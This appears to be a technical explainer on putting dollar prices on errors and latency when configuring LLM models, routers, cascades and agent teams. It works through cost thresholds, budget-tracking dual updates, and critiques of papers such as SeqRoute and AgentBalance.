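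The probability of a lawsuit after an error is 0.067%, or one in 1,500, and multiplying it by $500,000 gives $333. Yet Zellinger and Thomson open the same passage by pricing an error at "about $1,000", and they later use a range of $100 to $1,000. Their inputs support $333, and reaching $1,000 would require an error rate of one in 300 diagnoses instead of one in 100.

The error rate is the weakest input, and the price is inversely proportional to it. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong, the price would drop to $67. The calculation also assumes that every claim costs the mean payout, so it overstates the price if many claims end without payment.

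A larger omission, in the opposite direction, is the harm to patients. Under this calculation, 1,499 of every 1,500 diagnostic errors cost nothing because no lawsuit follows. The definition by indifference includes only the deploying organisation's losses, so a hospital that cares about its patients would have to add a much larger sum for that harm.

A firm's existing spending on accuracy gives another estimate of its price of error. If it pays a reviewer $2 per document and the reviewer catches an error in one document out of 20, it pays $40 for each error avoided. Its price of error is probably at least $40, unless it pays for the review only because a regulator requires it.

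When the cost of errors varies, an operator who must choose one configuration in advance should set the price of an error to the mean cost. The reward is linear in the price, so averaging the reward over possible prices gives the same result as using the average price. If 999 errors in 1,000 cost nothing and one costs $100,000, the price should be $100. Zellinger and Thomson instead average the reward over a range of possible prices, choosing the best configuration separately for each, which assumes that the operator will know the price before choosing.

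### The test on hard mathematics

Zellinger and Thomson used their reward to ask when reasoning models are worth the extra money. They tested six models on 500 questions of the highest difficulty from MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, using only questions with numeric answers. Three of the models write out long reasoning (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B), and three do not (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B). The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per query and took up to 10 times as long.

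The price of error at which reasoning models become the better choice depends on where in the paper one looks:

| Price of latency | Abstract, introduction or conclusion | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0.01 | $0.20 |
| Up to $5 per minute | not given | $10 |
| $10 per minute | $10 | $100 |

Zellinger and Thomson do not explain the discrepancies. The $0.20 figure comes from comparing the average reward of the three reasoning models with that of the other three, so comparing the best model of each kind might give a lower figure. The difference between $0.01 and $0.20 does not matter for a hospital. But a company that sorts product photos and loses 5 cents on each mistake would make opposite choices depending on which figure it used.

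To show how low $0.20 is, Zellinger and Thomson imagine a worker who needs five minutes to redo a botched task. That time costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour (they round to $2). The example assumes that somebody notices the mistake. An unnoticed error may cost much more, or nothing.

As in the four-configuration example, a price on waiting raises the threshold because the better model is slower. If waiting is priced at $10 per minute, and a reasoning model takes a minute longer per task but avoids one error in every ten tasks, waiting alone adds $100 to the threshold.

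These thresholds come from June 2025 prices and models. A threshold is the extra cost of the better model divided by the number of errors it avoids, so the threshold falls when reasoning gets cheaper and rises when the cheap model's error rate gets closer to the better model's. The questions also came from the public training portion of the benchmark, so the models may have seen some of them before.

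### When a cascade is worth having

The same paper tests cascades with each non-reasoning model as the first stage and Qwen3 235B as the second. After answering, the first model judged whether its answer was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" served as its confidence. Zellinger and Thomson set the confidence cut-off on 250 questions and measured the results on the other 250.

When waiting cost nothing, sending every query straight to Qwen3 generally beat the cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $0.50 a minute and to $1,000 when it cost $10 a minute, because a cascade answers many queries without calling the slow model.

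Their formula for a cascade's error rate explains what a good first stage needs:

e = (1 − p)·e_small + p·e_big + Cov(D, big model wrong) − Cov(D, small model wrong).

Here p is the share of queries passed on, D marks whether a query is one of them, and e_small and e_big are the two models' error rates. The first two terms give the error rate if queries were passed on at random. The covariances measure how much more often each model is wrong on the passed queries. Suppose the small model is wrong on 30% of queries and the big one on 10%, and the cascade passes on 40%. Passing at random would give 22% errors. If the passed queries include most of the small model's mistakes, with a covariance of 0.12, and are slightly harder for the big model too, with a covariance of 0.02, the rate is 12%, two points worse than the big model alone. If the cascade saves 2 cents a query, it is the better choice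 only when an error costs less than $1.

One cascade, with Llama 3.1 405B as its first stage, was an exception and beat Qwen3 at most combinations of prices, including up to $10,000 per error and $10 per minute of waiting. Llama 405B did worse than the smaller Llama 70B on these questions, but it was much better at detecting its own mistakes.

This exception may be unreliable. At $10,000 per error, token costs hardly count, so the cascade must have made fewer mistakes than Qwen3 alone, but a single error in the 250 questions changes the average reward by $40. Llama 405B also graded every model's answers and may have graded its own too generously. Zellinger and Thomson think this effect is limited because the grader could see the correct answer.

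The cascades in this test could also save little money. All three first-stage models cost more per token than Qwen3, so a cascade was cheaper only because those models generated fewer tokens. In OpenAI's GPT-6 family, the largest model's price is 100 times the smallest's, and a cascade that used both could be worthwhile at much higher prices of error.

### What a second costs at list price

Providers now sell the same model at several speeds, and the differences in price put a market value on waiting. In OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), 750 output tokens per second is up to 14 times GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed, which puts the standard speed at about 54. Fast mode is up to 2.5 times the standard speed at twice the price, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*. For Ultrafast, CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* gives six times the standard price. If that multiple applies to GPT-5.6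 Sol, which had Ultrafast only as a limited preview, a 1,000-token reply costs:

| Service | Output charge | Writing time | Price of each second saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0.02 | 18.7 s | – |
| Fast | $0.04 | 7.5 s | $0.0018 ($6.40 an hour) |
| Ultrafast | $0.12 | 1.3 s | $0.013 ($47 an hour) |

A customer who chooses fast mode but declines Ultrafast is therefore willing to pay between $6.40 and $47 to save an hour of waiting. One who stays with standard service either would pay less than $6.40, has nobody waiting, or has never looked at the options.

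Batch processing extends the scale to lower values of delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both halve their token prices for it. On a job that costs $1 at standard rates, batch saves 50 cents, so if the result arrives ten hours later, batch is the better choice for anyone who values the delay at less than 5 cents an hour. This is usually true of overnight data processing. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against running such jobs on fast mode, and Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

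The figures for fast mode are lower bounds because the advertised speeds are maximums. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives a service target of more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time. At 80 tokens per second, the reply takes 12.5 seconds and the price of time saved rises to about $11.70 an hour.

Long inputs raise the price of each hour that fast mode saves. Fast mode doubles the price of every token, but according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, it mainly increases writing speed rather than reducing the time to the first token. The 40-round agent session would cost an extra $1.34 in fast mode on Opus 5.5. If the model normally writes 50 tokens a second, the session's 20,000 output tokens take 400 seconds at standard speed and 160 in fast mode. The operator therefore pays about $20 for each hour saved, compared with $6 if only output tokens are counted.

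Switching on fast mode halfway through a conversation costs more still, because Anthropic then charges the full uncached rate for the whole history. For 100,000 tokens of history on Opus 5.5, that is 80 cents, compared with 2 cents to reread them from the cache at standard speed. If the user wants only one 1,000-token reply in fast mode, the time saved costs about $240 an hour.

List prices can change much faster than the value of people's time. Fast mode for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold speed-up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. At 50 tokens a second, an hour saved on Opus 4.6 cost $37.50, against $6 on Opus 5.5. An operator who had put $37.50 into a reward would now be overpaying for speed. It is safer to estimate the price of latency from the value of users' time, for instance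 from wages if employees are waiting, and to use list prices only to decide which tier to buy.

### Is a second always worth the same?

A single price of latency assumes that each second costs as much as the last. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, model buyers for whom this is not true. A buyer's value from a task is

w · x^α · y^β · (L_max − L)^γ,

where w is the buyer's willingness to pay, x and y are the input and output tokens, L is the latency and L_max is the longest wait the buyer will tolerate. The exponent γ measures impatience, and the difference L_max − L is the slack before the deadline.

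Differentiating with respect to L shows that one second is worth γ times the value of the task, divided by the slack. For a buyer with γ = 0.2 and an answer worth $1 when 50 seconds of slack remain, one more second of delay costs 0.4 cents. With 5 seconds left, the answer is worth 63 cents and a second costs 2.5 cents, six times as much. A constant price of latency can approximate this buyer's preferences around a typical waiting time but will be far too low close to a deadline.

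The paper is mainly about how a seller should price speed when it doesn't know how impatient each buyer is. Its central theorem is that if the faster of two hardware tiers improves the result more for impatient buyers than for patient ones, some pair of prices leads the impatient to choose the fast tier and the patient to choose the slow one. McDougall and Sankaralingam tested this condition with speed measurements for Llama 3 70B on two generations of Nvidia chips, and it held in 87 of 105 combinations of settings. Most of the failures occurred where buyers were willing to pay little compared with the hardware cost.

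In one set of simulations, the seller earned 26% to 66% more from two tiers than from the best single tier when buyers would wait 30 to 100 seconds. When buyers would wait only 10 seconds, the seller earned 20% less from two tiers. When buyers were willing to pay ten times as much, the gains mostly disappeared because the faster chip was then the better choice for nearly everyone.

The theorem gives operators a reason to treat a customer's choice of service tier as evidence of impatience. However, it assumes that willingness to pay and impatience are unrelated. A trading desk may have both a lot of money and urgent work, so its purchase of a fast tier would be weak evidence of which one led to it. The model also leaves out competing sellers and queues, and its buyers are simulated, so it cannot supply an actual price for a second of latency.

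### Choosing from a plot

An operator without any dollar figures can sweep the weights and pick the point that looks best. This takes the least preparation and lets a manager react to concrete options. But people tend to pick the bend in the curve, and where the bend appears depends on the scale of the axes. A frontier that flattens sharply on a linear cost axis may look almost straight on a logarithmic one.

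The operator can still turn the choice into a price afterwards. In the four-configuration example, an operator who picks B and puts no price on waiting has implicitly priced an error at between $0.20 and $1.70. If that range seems absurd for the business, the operator should choose again. Recording the range with the choice also lets the operator apply it to the new frontier when a new model comes out.

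Zellinger and Thomson recommend working in the opposite direction, by tabulating the best model for many combinations of prices. They found that the same model often stays best over a wide range of prices.

Dividing cost by accuracy lets an operator compare models without setting a price, but it makes sense only if the operator can detect wrong answers for free and retry until one is right. A model that is right half the time at 1 cent a query costs 2 cents per correct answer, while one that is right 95% of the time at 5 cents costs 5.3 cents. The first model has the lower ratio, even though half its answers are wrong. Zellinger and Thomson object that even with free detection, retrying does not reliably produce a correct answer, because a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again.

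### Prices or budgets?

Zellinger and Thomson conclude from their results that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually buy the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than inference. Even reasoning models cost them 1 to 10 cents a query, which is small next to a wage. They suspect that the habit of setting cost budgets comes from the IT industry and will matter less once AI earns revenue instead of being a cost to control. Much of the research on routers and cascades starts from a budget, including the routing rule by Dekoninck and colleagues and the FrugalGPT cascade.

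The stakes settle most cases. Take a query with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. It costs 6 cents on GPT-6 Astra and 0.06 cents on GPT-6 Luna. Suppose that Astra avoids five errors per 100 queries, so that it pays for itself once an error costs more than $1.19. Three invented services then compare as follows:

| Service | Queries per month | Cost of an error | Extra spending on Astra | Value of errors avoided |
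|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging products | 100 million | $0.01 | $5.9 million | $50,000 |
| Answering customers | 1 million | $1 | $59,400 | $50,000 |
| Suggesting diagnoses | 1,000 | $333 | $59 | $16,650 |

Zellinger and Thomson are clearly right about the diagnoses and wrong about the product tags. The customer service case is so close to the threshold that a better estimate of either the error price or the accuracy gap could change the answer.

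Query volume does not affect the threshold, since it multiplies both columns equally, but it does affect whether tuning is worthwhile. A service with 1,000 queries a month can save at most $59 by using a cheaper model, which is less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time to test it. At 100 million queries, saving a tenth of a cent per query is worth $100,000 a month, so tuning is worthwhile even if the operator keeps an expensive model for the difficult queries.

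The advice to buy the best model has a mixed record with newer models. Anthropic charges twice as much for new input and output on Fable 5.2 as on Opus 5.5, but the same for rereading cached text, so the 40-round session costs $2.23 instead of $1.34. In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, by 7.6 points on FrontierSWE v2, also a coding benchmark, and by 20 points on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work. If those scores are the share of tasks completed, the extra 89 cents would be worth paying when a failure costs more than about $25 on FrontierCode, $12 on FrontierSWE and $4.45 on the Remote Labor Index.

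A failed piece of professional work will often cost more than that. But most of the benchmark runs used the highest effort setting, and a real session at that setting could easily cost ten times as much as the invented one, which would raise the thresholds tenfold. Anthropic itself recommends starting with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work.

Price is also an unreliable guide to which model is best. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per output token as Opus 5.5, yet it scored 2.7 points lower on FrontierCode 2.0. On a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2. Operators who want to pay for accuracy therefore still have to measure it on their own tasks.

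A budget is the better starting point when money is limited, as with a research grant or a free service that earns nothing from extra accuracy. It also suits companies that have promised customers a fixed fee, and work whose errors nobody can price, such as drafting poems. Even then, the operator can check what the limit implies. If the diagnosis service had only $30 a month, it could send about half of its queries to Astra. The cap would save roughly $30 a month but leave 25 avoidable errors, which at $333 each would cost $8,325.

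## How can the weights be adjusted to meet a fixed budget?

An operator with a fixed budget has to find the cost weight that meets it, but sometimes no weight matches the budget exactly. In the four-configuration example with free waiting, the choice jumps from D at 20 cents to B at 3 cents when the weight rises above 0.588 per dollar (counting full accuracy as 1), so no weight gives a cost of 10 cents.

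When queries vary in difficulty, the jumps shrink and an operator can find a weight that meets the budget on last month's traffic. The same weight may miss the budget next month if queries get longer and so cost more. A price cut can also raise spending, as it did for the operator who priced an error at $1.60 when D's price fell from 20 to 18 cents.

Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, measured this drift with a router that chose among three models on 1,824 benchmark prompts. In the middle third of the run, the price of the most expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dropped to almost nothing, and it then went back up. The table gives spending in the final third as a multiple of the budget:

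| Budget per request | Fixed weight | Fixed weight, router told the new prices | Weight adjusted after each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0003 | 1.09 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| $0.00066 | 0.61 | 2.14 | 1.00 |
| $0.0019 | 3.26 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Even with the correct prices, the router with a fixed weight spent more than twice one of its budgets. A fixed weight also fails when a model gets worse without notice. In a second test, one model's quality dropped by about 18% while its price stayed the same. A router without budget control moved that model's traffic to other models and overshot its target by up to 6.9 times.

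### The dual update

The usual remedy is to change the weight after every request, or every batch, with a rule called the dual update:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step × (observed cost − budget)).

The weight rises after overspending and falls after underspending, and the maximum keeps it from going negative. The step sets how strongly it reacts. With a step of 0.1, each query that D answers costs 10 cents too much and raises the weight by 0.01. Each query that B answers costs 7 cents less than the budget and lowers it by 0.007. Starting from 0.590, the first six queries go as follows:

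| Query | Weight before | Configuration | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.590 | B | 0.583 |
| 2 | 0.583 | D | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.593 | B | 0.586 |
| 4 | 0.586 | D | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.596 | B | 0.589 |
| 6 | 0.589 | B | 0.582 |

The pattern repeats every 17 queries, with seven going to D and ten to B. This matches the best random mix, which sends 41% of queries to D. The average cost is exactly the budgeted 10 cents, although neither configuration costs that much on its own. The weight stays within 0.01 of 0.588, the shadow price of money at this budget.

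The reason is simple bookkeeping. As long as the weight stays above zero, every update adds the step times that query's overspending, so

total overspending = (final weight − starting weight) / step.

If the weight stays in a narrow range, total overspending stays bounded no matter how many queries arrive, and average overspending per query shrinks towards zero. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) therefore interpret the weight as a memory of past shortfalls. An operator who starts the weight at zero sends the first 59 queries to D and overspends by $5.90, which adds only about 0.06 cents to the average cost over 10,000 queries. The price cut from 20 to 18 cents raises the threshold from 0.588 to 0.667, and the system overspends by about 78 cents in total before the weight settles. With the weight fixed at 0.6, it would overspend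 by 8 cents on every query.

In this example, which queries go to D depends on timing. A router that estimates quality for each query can use the same changing weight and choose D for the queries that gain most from it.

When there are two budgets, each has its own weight, which is updated separately. If the limits are 10 cents and 25 seconds and only the time limit binds, the cost weight falls to zero and the latency weight settles around 0.2 percentage points per second. *TriRoute* (2026) applies the same idea inside a single model, with a separate weight for each computing resource and a running average of each resource's use in place of the latest value.

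Taberner-Miller also smooths the observed cost, so that one expensive request does not change the weight sharply, and divides it by the budget, so that the same step size works for large and small budgets. The router kept within about 4% of every budget that limited its spending. At $0.00023 per request, it reached 92% of Gemini's quality at 2% of the cost by sending 56% of prompts to a small Llama model and 44% to Mistral Large. Mixing the two models explains nearly all of this result, since their average scores imply that a random split in the same proportions would have scored 0.850, against about 0.857 for the router. The router also penalises the logarithm of each model's price, so its weight cannot be read directly as dollars per error.

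### A floor on quality

Some operators would rather fix a minimum quality and pay as little as possible for it. The problem then becomes

minimise C(x), subject to Q(x) ≥ q,

where q is the quality floor. The update is a mirror image:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step × (floor − observed quality)).

This weight multiplies quality and rises when quality falls below the floor. When cost is in dollars and quality is accuracy, the weight is the price of an error. With B and D and a floor of 85%, it fluctuates around $1.70, half of the queries go to D, and the average cost is 11.5 cents. The operator can compare the weight with what an error costs the business. If an error costs only 50 cents, a floor of 85% is too high.

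*PROTEUS* (Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru, 2026) uses this update to train a router that takes the accuracy floor as an input. On held-out data from two routing benchmarks, average accuracy met every floor tested. When the floor changed during a run of 1,000 queries, the router met it 77% of the time on one benchmark and 82% to 86% on the other. The router also tended to exceed the floor, which costs the operator extra money. On the second benchmark, it reached 92.3% accuracy for floors of 85% to 88%.

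The multiplier's contribution looks small. Without it, accuracy fell by 0.27 points on one benchmark and 0.53 on the other, probably because the training reward already shifts its emphasis from cost to quality as the floor rises. Bhatti and colleagues also freeze the weight once the router is deployed, so it no longer reacts to shortfalls, and the router must be retrained if prices change a lot.

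A live version would need a steady supply of quality scores, which, unlike costs, do not appear on the bill.

### What the theory guarantees

A conversation or an agent's run, unlike a single query, involves a series of choices, each of which affects the next. Mathematicians model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In a constrained version, the policy, or rule for choosing actions, must also keep expected total or average costs within set limits.

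Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, turned these problems into linear programs whose unknowns are occupation measures, which record how often the system takes each action in each state. Expected quality and cost are linear in these frequencies, even when they depend on the policy in a complicated way. The program's dual variables include the penalty weights. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had shown that the program and its dual have the same optimal value under suitable conditions, even with a countably infinite number of states.

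As with a fixed list of configurations, the best policy needs little randomisation. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on average cost, the system never needs to randomise in more than K states. If every query looks alike, there is only one state, and a single budget requires randomising only between B and D.

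Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, extended the result to continuous states and actions. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Rewards are bounded.
- At least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).
- The policy can be any rule, including any randomised one.

The set of occupation measures is convex, so given the best policies for two budgets, some policy has the average of their costs and the average of their qualities. The best achievable quality is therefore a concave function of the budget, and mixing policies closes the 2.1-point gap at C.

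A 10-cent budget satisfies Slater's condition because B costs 3 cents. With a budget of half a cent, even A would cost too much, and the dual update would raise the weight forever. An operator can therefore treat a weight that keeps climbing as a sign that the budget is impossible to meet.

Even with a zero duality gap, the right weight may not identify the right policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in another. Under any fixed weights, either the best behaviour breaks the requirements or all behaviours tie and the weights don't determine which to choose. If the weights keep updating, the agent switches between behaviours and meets the requirements on average. An operator who stops the updates and keeps the last weight therefore can't count on a good policy. With B and D,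 freezing the weight at 0.586 would send every query to D.

### Step size, delay and imperfect learners

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, while the weight is being updated, average quality falls short of the best possible by at most half the step times the square of the largest deviation from the limit. In the B and D example, the largest deviation is 10 cents, so a step of 0.1 lowers quality by at most 0.05 percentage points. With a step of 100, the bound is 50 points, which guarantees almost nothing. If the weight starts at zero, the system then cycles through D, A and B and spends 8 cents on average to solve 80% of tasks, the same share that B alone solves for 3 cents.

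A very small step is safe in the long run but adjusts the weight slowly. With a step of 0.001 and a starting weight of zero, the system would overspend by $588 before the weight reached the required level. When Bhatti and colleagues trained the router, steps above 1.0 made the weight jump from 0 to 1.8 within hundreds of updates, while steps below 0.1 slowed convergence, so they settled on 0.4.

The update tends to overshoot because it reacts only to accumulated error. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) identified the update as integral control. They added terms for the current error and its rate of change, which damped the swings in their simulated robot tasks. However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and the plain update on its own tasks, even after a lot of tuning.

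Delayed quality scores make the swings worse. Suppose the operator uses the 85% floor with B and D, a step of $0.10, and scores that arrive 100 queries late. Ignoring chance variation in the answers, the weight keeps rising for 100 queries after the system switches to D, because the incoming scores are still for B's answers. The system ends up alternating between 200 queries on D and 200 on B, and the weight swings between $1.20 and $2.20. Average quality is still 85%, but it is only 80% for customers who arrive while the system is using B. With a step five times as large, the weight would fall to zero during each swing and the system would start using A, which solves only 70% of tasks. Taberner-Miller's router can accept late scores, but the tests did not include delays.

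Learning the policy with a neural network adds another error, because the network may be unable to express the best policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that the resulting loss grows in proportion to this error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, an error of 0.01 reduces the total by at most 2% of the highest possible value. But they concede that typical networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action, and so cannot express every randomised policy. The convergence result also assumes that the learner comes close to the best policy at every weight, which nobody can check for a large network.

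### A budget for a whole session

*SeqRoute* handles a budget that covers a whole conversation. A router that treats each question separately may spend the whole budget on an easy opening question and have nothing left for a hard one later. The usual dual methods are unstable, especially when the system learns only from past data, so *SeqRoute* instead gives the router a state that includes the conversation so far and the share of the budget that is left.

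It chooses between two Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion that costs ten times as much per token. The researchers built training data from 10,000 opening questions. Both models answered at each of up to four turns, and the small model wrote the user's follow-up questions. A separate model scored each answer. The researchers then replayed every conversation under five budgets and subtracted 5 points whenever the budget ran out, which gave 2.38 million training examples without any new model calls.

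The training method, conservative Q-learning, learns from recorded data to predict the total future score of each choice. It lowers the prediction for choices that are rare in the data. The data contains few calls to the large model when little money is left, so the router learns to avoid them.

At each turn, the router picks the model with the highest value of Q − λ·c, where Q is the predicted score and c is a fixed estimate of the model's cost, 188 for the small model and 2,000 for the large one. Because λ enters only at this point, one policy covers many trade-offs. With a session budget of 5,000 cost units, the test on 10,000 conversations gave:

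| Policy | Average cost | Sessions that ran out of money | Turns using the large model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 914 | 0.1% | 0% | −2.94 |
| Large model only | 5,146 | 70.9% | 100% | −4.16 |
| Simple budget rule | 3,837 | 0.1% | 57.4% | −2.94 |
| Imitation of the logged choices | 3,482 | 31.8% | 47.6% | −3.65 |
| SeqRoute, λ = 0 | 3,275 | 24.3% | 39.3% | −3.44 |
| SeqRoute, λ = 0.00003 | 2,528 | 18.1% | 24.6% | −3.32 |
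| SeqRoute, λ = 0.0001 | 1,400 | 7.2% | 5.6% | −3.10 |
| SeqRoute, λ = 0.0005 | 921 | 0.3% | 0.1% | −2.95 |

SeqRoute does better than imitation on every measure. Its headline saving of 73.5% is also relative to imitation, but it comes from the last row, where SeqRoute almost never uses the large model. No SeqRoute setting scores higher than either the small model alone or the simple rule, which uses the large model whenever the remaining budget per turn can pay for it. When λ is zero, nearly a quarter of sessions still run out of money.

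The score is a weak measure of quality. It adds up the scores of answers along the recorded conversation, so it mostly rewards not running out of money. Without the penalty for running out, SeqRoute's answers scored lower than those from random routing at the same cost. The totals are also negative even where almost no session runs out, although the paper defines each answer's score as between 0 and 1.

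The evidence for tracking the remaining budget is stronger. At λ = 0.0005, a version of the router without access to the remaining budget spent 1,762, compared with 921 for the router that had it, and 7.6% of its sessions ran out, compared with 0.3%. Training on five budgets helped less, reducing failures at the tightest budget tested from 83.3% to 79.4% but increasing them at the three larger ones. One policy can therefore serve many budgets, but the operator still has to find a suitable λ for each.

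### What an average budget leaves open

A low average cost doesn't rule out expensive requests, just as a low average latency doesn't rule out slow ones. If 999 requests cost 5 cents each and one runaway agent costs $50, the average is just under 10 cents. In general, the average guarantees only that at most one request in k costs k times the average or more, so with a 10-cent average, up to one request in 100 could cost $10.

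Saute RL measures the problem in a simulated driving task in which the car incurs a cost for entering hazards. A method that limited the average cost with a penalty weight had a mean cost of 16.65 per run, but the worst tenth of runs had costs of 51 or more. A method that kept the remaining budget in the state, as SeqRoute does, had a mean cost of 0.22, and at least 99% of its runs had no cost. The two methods performed the task about equally well.

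Hard limits on single requests need a separate rule. *GAR* (2026), a router with a carbon budget, adjusts a weight to keep average emissions down, but it first discards any model that would break its limit on 95th-percentile latency. If no model qualifies, it picks the one that exceeds the limit by the least. An operator can also cap an agent's tokens or rounds, though some tasks will then stop unfinished.

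The reward can also penalize answers that break the time limit, instead of penalizing each second. Suppose it subtracts 0.2 per dollar, and 10 percentage points whenever an answer takes more than 30 seconds. The scores are then 0.698 for A, 0.794 for B, 0.800 for C and 0.760 for D. C now scores highest, although no weights on average cost and average time can select it. The dual update can set this penalty too, by raising it whenever more than 5% of recent answers were late, which amounts to enforcing a 95th-percentile latency limit of 30 seconds.

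Taberner-Miller points out that a per-request budget does not cap the total bill. At 10 cents each, 10,000 requests a day cost $1,000, and 30,000 cost $3,000. That is fine for a service that earns money on every request. An operator with a fixed daily sum can instead divide the money left by the number of requests still expected and use the result as the per-request budget in the next update.

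## How are such rewards used to configure routers and teams of agents?

In the examples so far, an operator chose among a few configurations that had already been measured. A team of agents has far too many configurations to measure each one. With four roles and ten models, an operator can assign the models in 10,000 ways. If each agent may or may not pass its output to any later one, there are 64 ways to connect the four, which makes 640,000 configurations even if the prompts stay fixed. Researchers therefore train a small program to propose a configuration for each query, using a scalarised reward as the training signal.

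### How AgentBalance builds a team

Cai, Ning and Liu (2025), in *AgentBalance*, start from the budget version of the problem. They then replace it with a scalarised reward for each query, which they call a "Lagrangian surrogate":

R = Perf − λ_tok·Tok − λ_lat·Lat,

where Perf is the score on the task, Tok the token cost and Lat the latency.

Cai and colleagues choose the models first and the connections between agents second. They found that changing the model shifted a team's cost and accuracy more than changing who talks to whom, and that the best pattern of communication depended on the models. Their system works in five steps:

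1. Before any query arrives, it gives each candidate model a rough score for quality, cost and latency, and keeps only the models on the frontier. Qwen2.5-72B drops out because Qwen3-32B is faster, cheaper and more accurate. The system then groups the remaining models into four pools, from weak to strong.
2. When a query arrives, a small language model estimates its difficulty, and the system picks one pool for the whole team. The estimator learned from a dataset that records what share of models solved each question.
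3. The system compares each role with the models in the pool and assigns a model to it, so that a critic and a programmer may run on different ones.
4. It drops agents that the query does not need, such as a psychologist on a mathematics problem, but always keeps at least two.
5. It decides which agents pass messages to which. It also predicts a limit on the longest chain of messages, and if a chain is too long, it removes that chain's least likely link until the chain fits.

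### Learning from one number

Steps 2 to 5 are all random draws from learned probabilities. Training runs the team on a query, calculates R and minimises the loss

−R·log p + λ_len·max(0, ℓ − ℓ_max),

where p is the product of the probabilities of the four choices, ℓ is the length of the longest chain and ℓ_max is the predicted limit. The first term is a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If R is positive, the update makes the same choices more likely next time, and if R is negative, it makes them less likely. Suppose the penalties add up to 0.1. A correct answer then has a reward of 0.9 and a wrong one −0.1, so successes change the probabilities far more than failures do. With both weights at zero, a wrong answer has a reward of exactly zero and the first term teaches nothing.

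All four choices receive the same reward R. If a team answers correctly but slowly because of one badly chosen model, the update treats the pool, the other models and the connections as equally responsible for the delay.

The second term discourages long chains. Training can shrink this term by shortening the chains or by raising the limit. Cai and colleagues found that latency fell steadily as they raised λ_len, so training seems to mainly shorten the chains. Chain length counts steps rather than seconds, though, so a chain of two slow reasoning models can take longer than a chain of four fast models.

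### What the weights imply in dollars

To get different operating points, Cai and colleagues train the system with four sets of weights. If the reward counts each query's cost in dollars, the weights for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, imply these prices:

| Cap on pool strength | Added to difficulty | λ_tok | λ_lat | Price of an error | Price of an hour's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
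| 1 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.005 | $0.025 | $0.45 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.001 | $0.10 | $0.36 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.0005 | $0.50 | $0.90 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | unlimited | – |

Saving an hour of waiting is worth less than a dollar at the first three settings, while OpenAI's customers pay at least $6.40 for each hour that fast mode saves. The weights seem chosen to spread the points along the frontier rather than to estimate what errors and delays cost a business.

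The settings in the first two columns also affect cost. The cap excludes the stronger pools, and the number added to the difficulty estimate pushes queries towards them. Both change together with the weights, so we can't tell from these four settings how much of the difference in cost comes from the weights.

Cai and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time. Raising λ_tok lowered cost and slightly reduced latency and accuracy. Raising λ_lat generally lowered latency but sometimes reduced accuracy. A higher difficulty offset slightly improved accuracy but increased cost and latency.

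These rewards do not enforce a budget. An operator with 20 cents to spend has to train the system at several cost weights, measure the resulting costs, and keep a setting that fits. A dual update would adjust the weight until the cost matched the limit, but AgentBalance does not include one.

### Results at matched budgets

Cai and colleagues tested the system on MMLU, MATH and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They trained it on only 20 problems for HumanEval and 40 for each of the others. Three of their 14 candidate models appear only in a test of transfer to new models. The first step always discards Qwen2.5-72B from the other 11, which leaves five Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning.

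Three of the four rival methods, AgentPrune, AgentDropout and G-Designer, give every agent the same model. The fourth, MasRouter, mixes models but settles the team's structure first. The table gives accuracy at the tightest and loosest of four budgets:

| Benchmark | Budget | AgentBalance | Best rival at the same token cost | Best rival at the same latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Tightest | 71.9% | 61.8% | 59.7% |
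| MMLU | Loosest | 88.0% | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| HumanEval | Tightest | 87.9% | 87.2% | 83.8% |
| HumanEval | Loosest | 95.5% | 95.5% | 93.9% |
| MATH | Tightest | 66.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| MATH | Loosest | 79.4% | 79.0% | 75.6% |

The lead is usually largest when the budget is tight, but under token budgets it is often small. On HumanEval, AgentBalance's lead at the tightest token budget is about 0.6 points, the equivalent of one problem.

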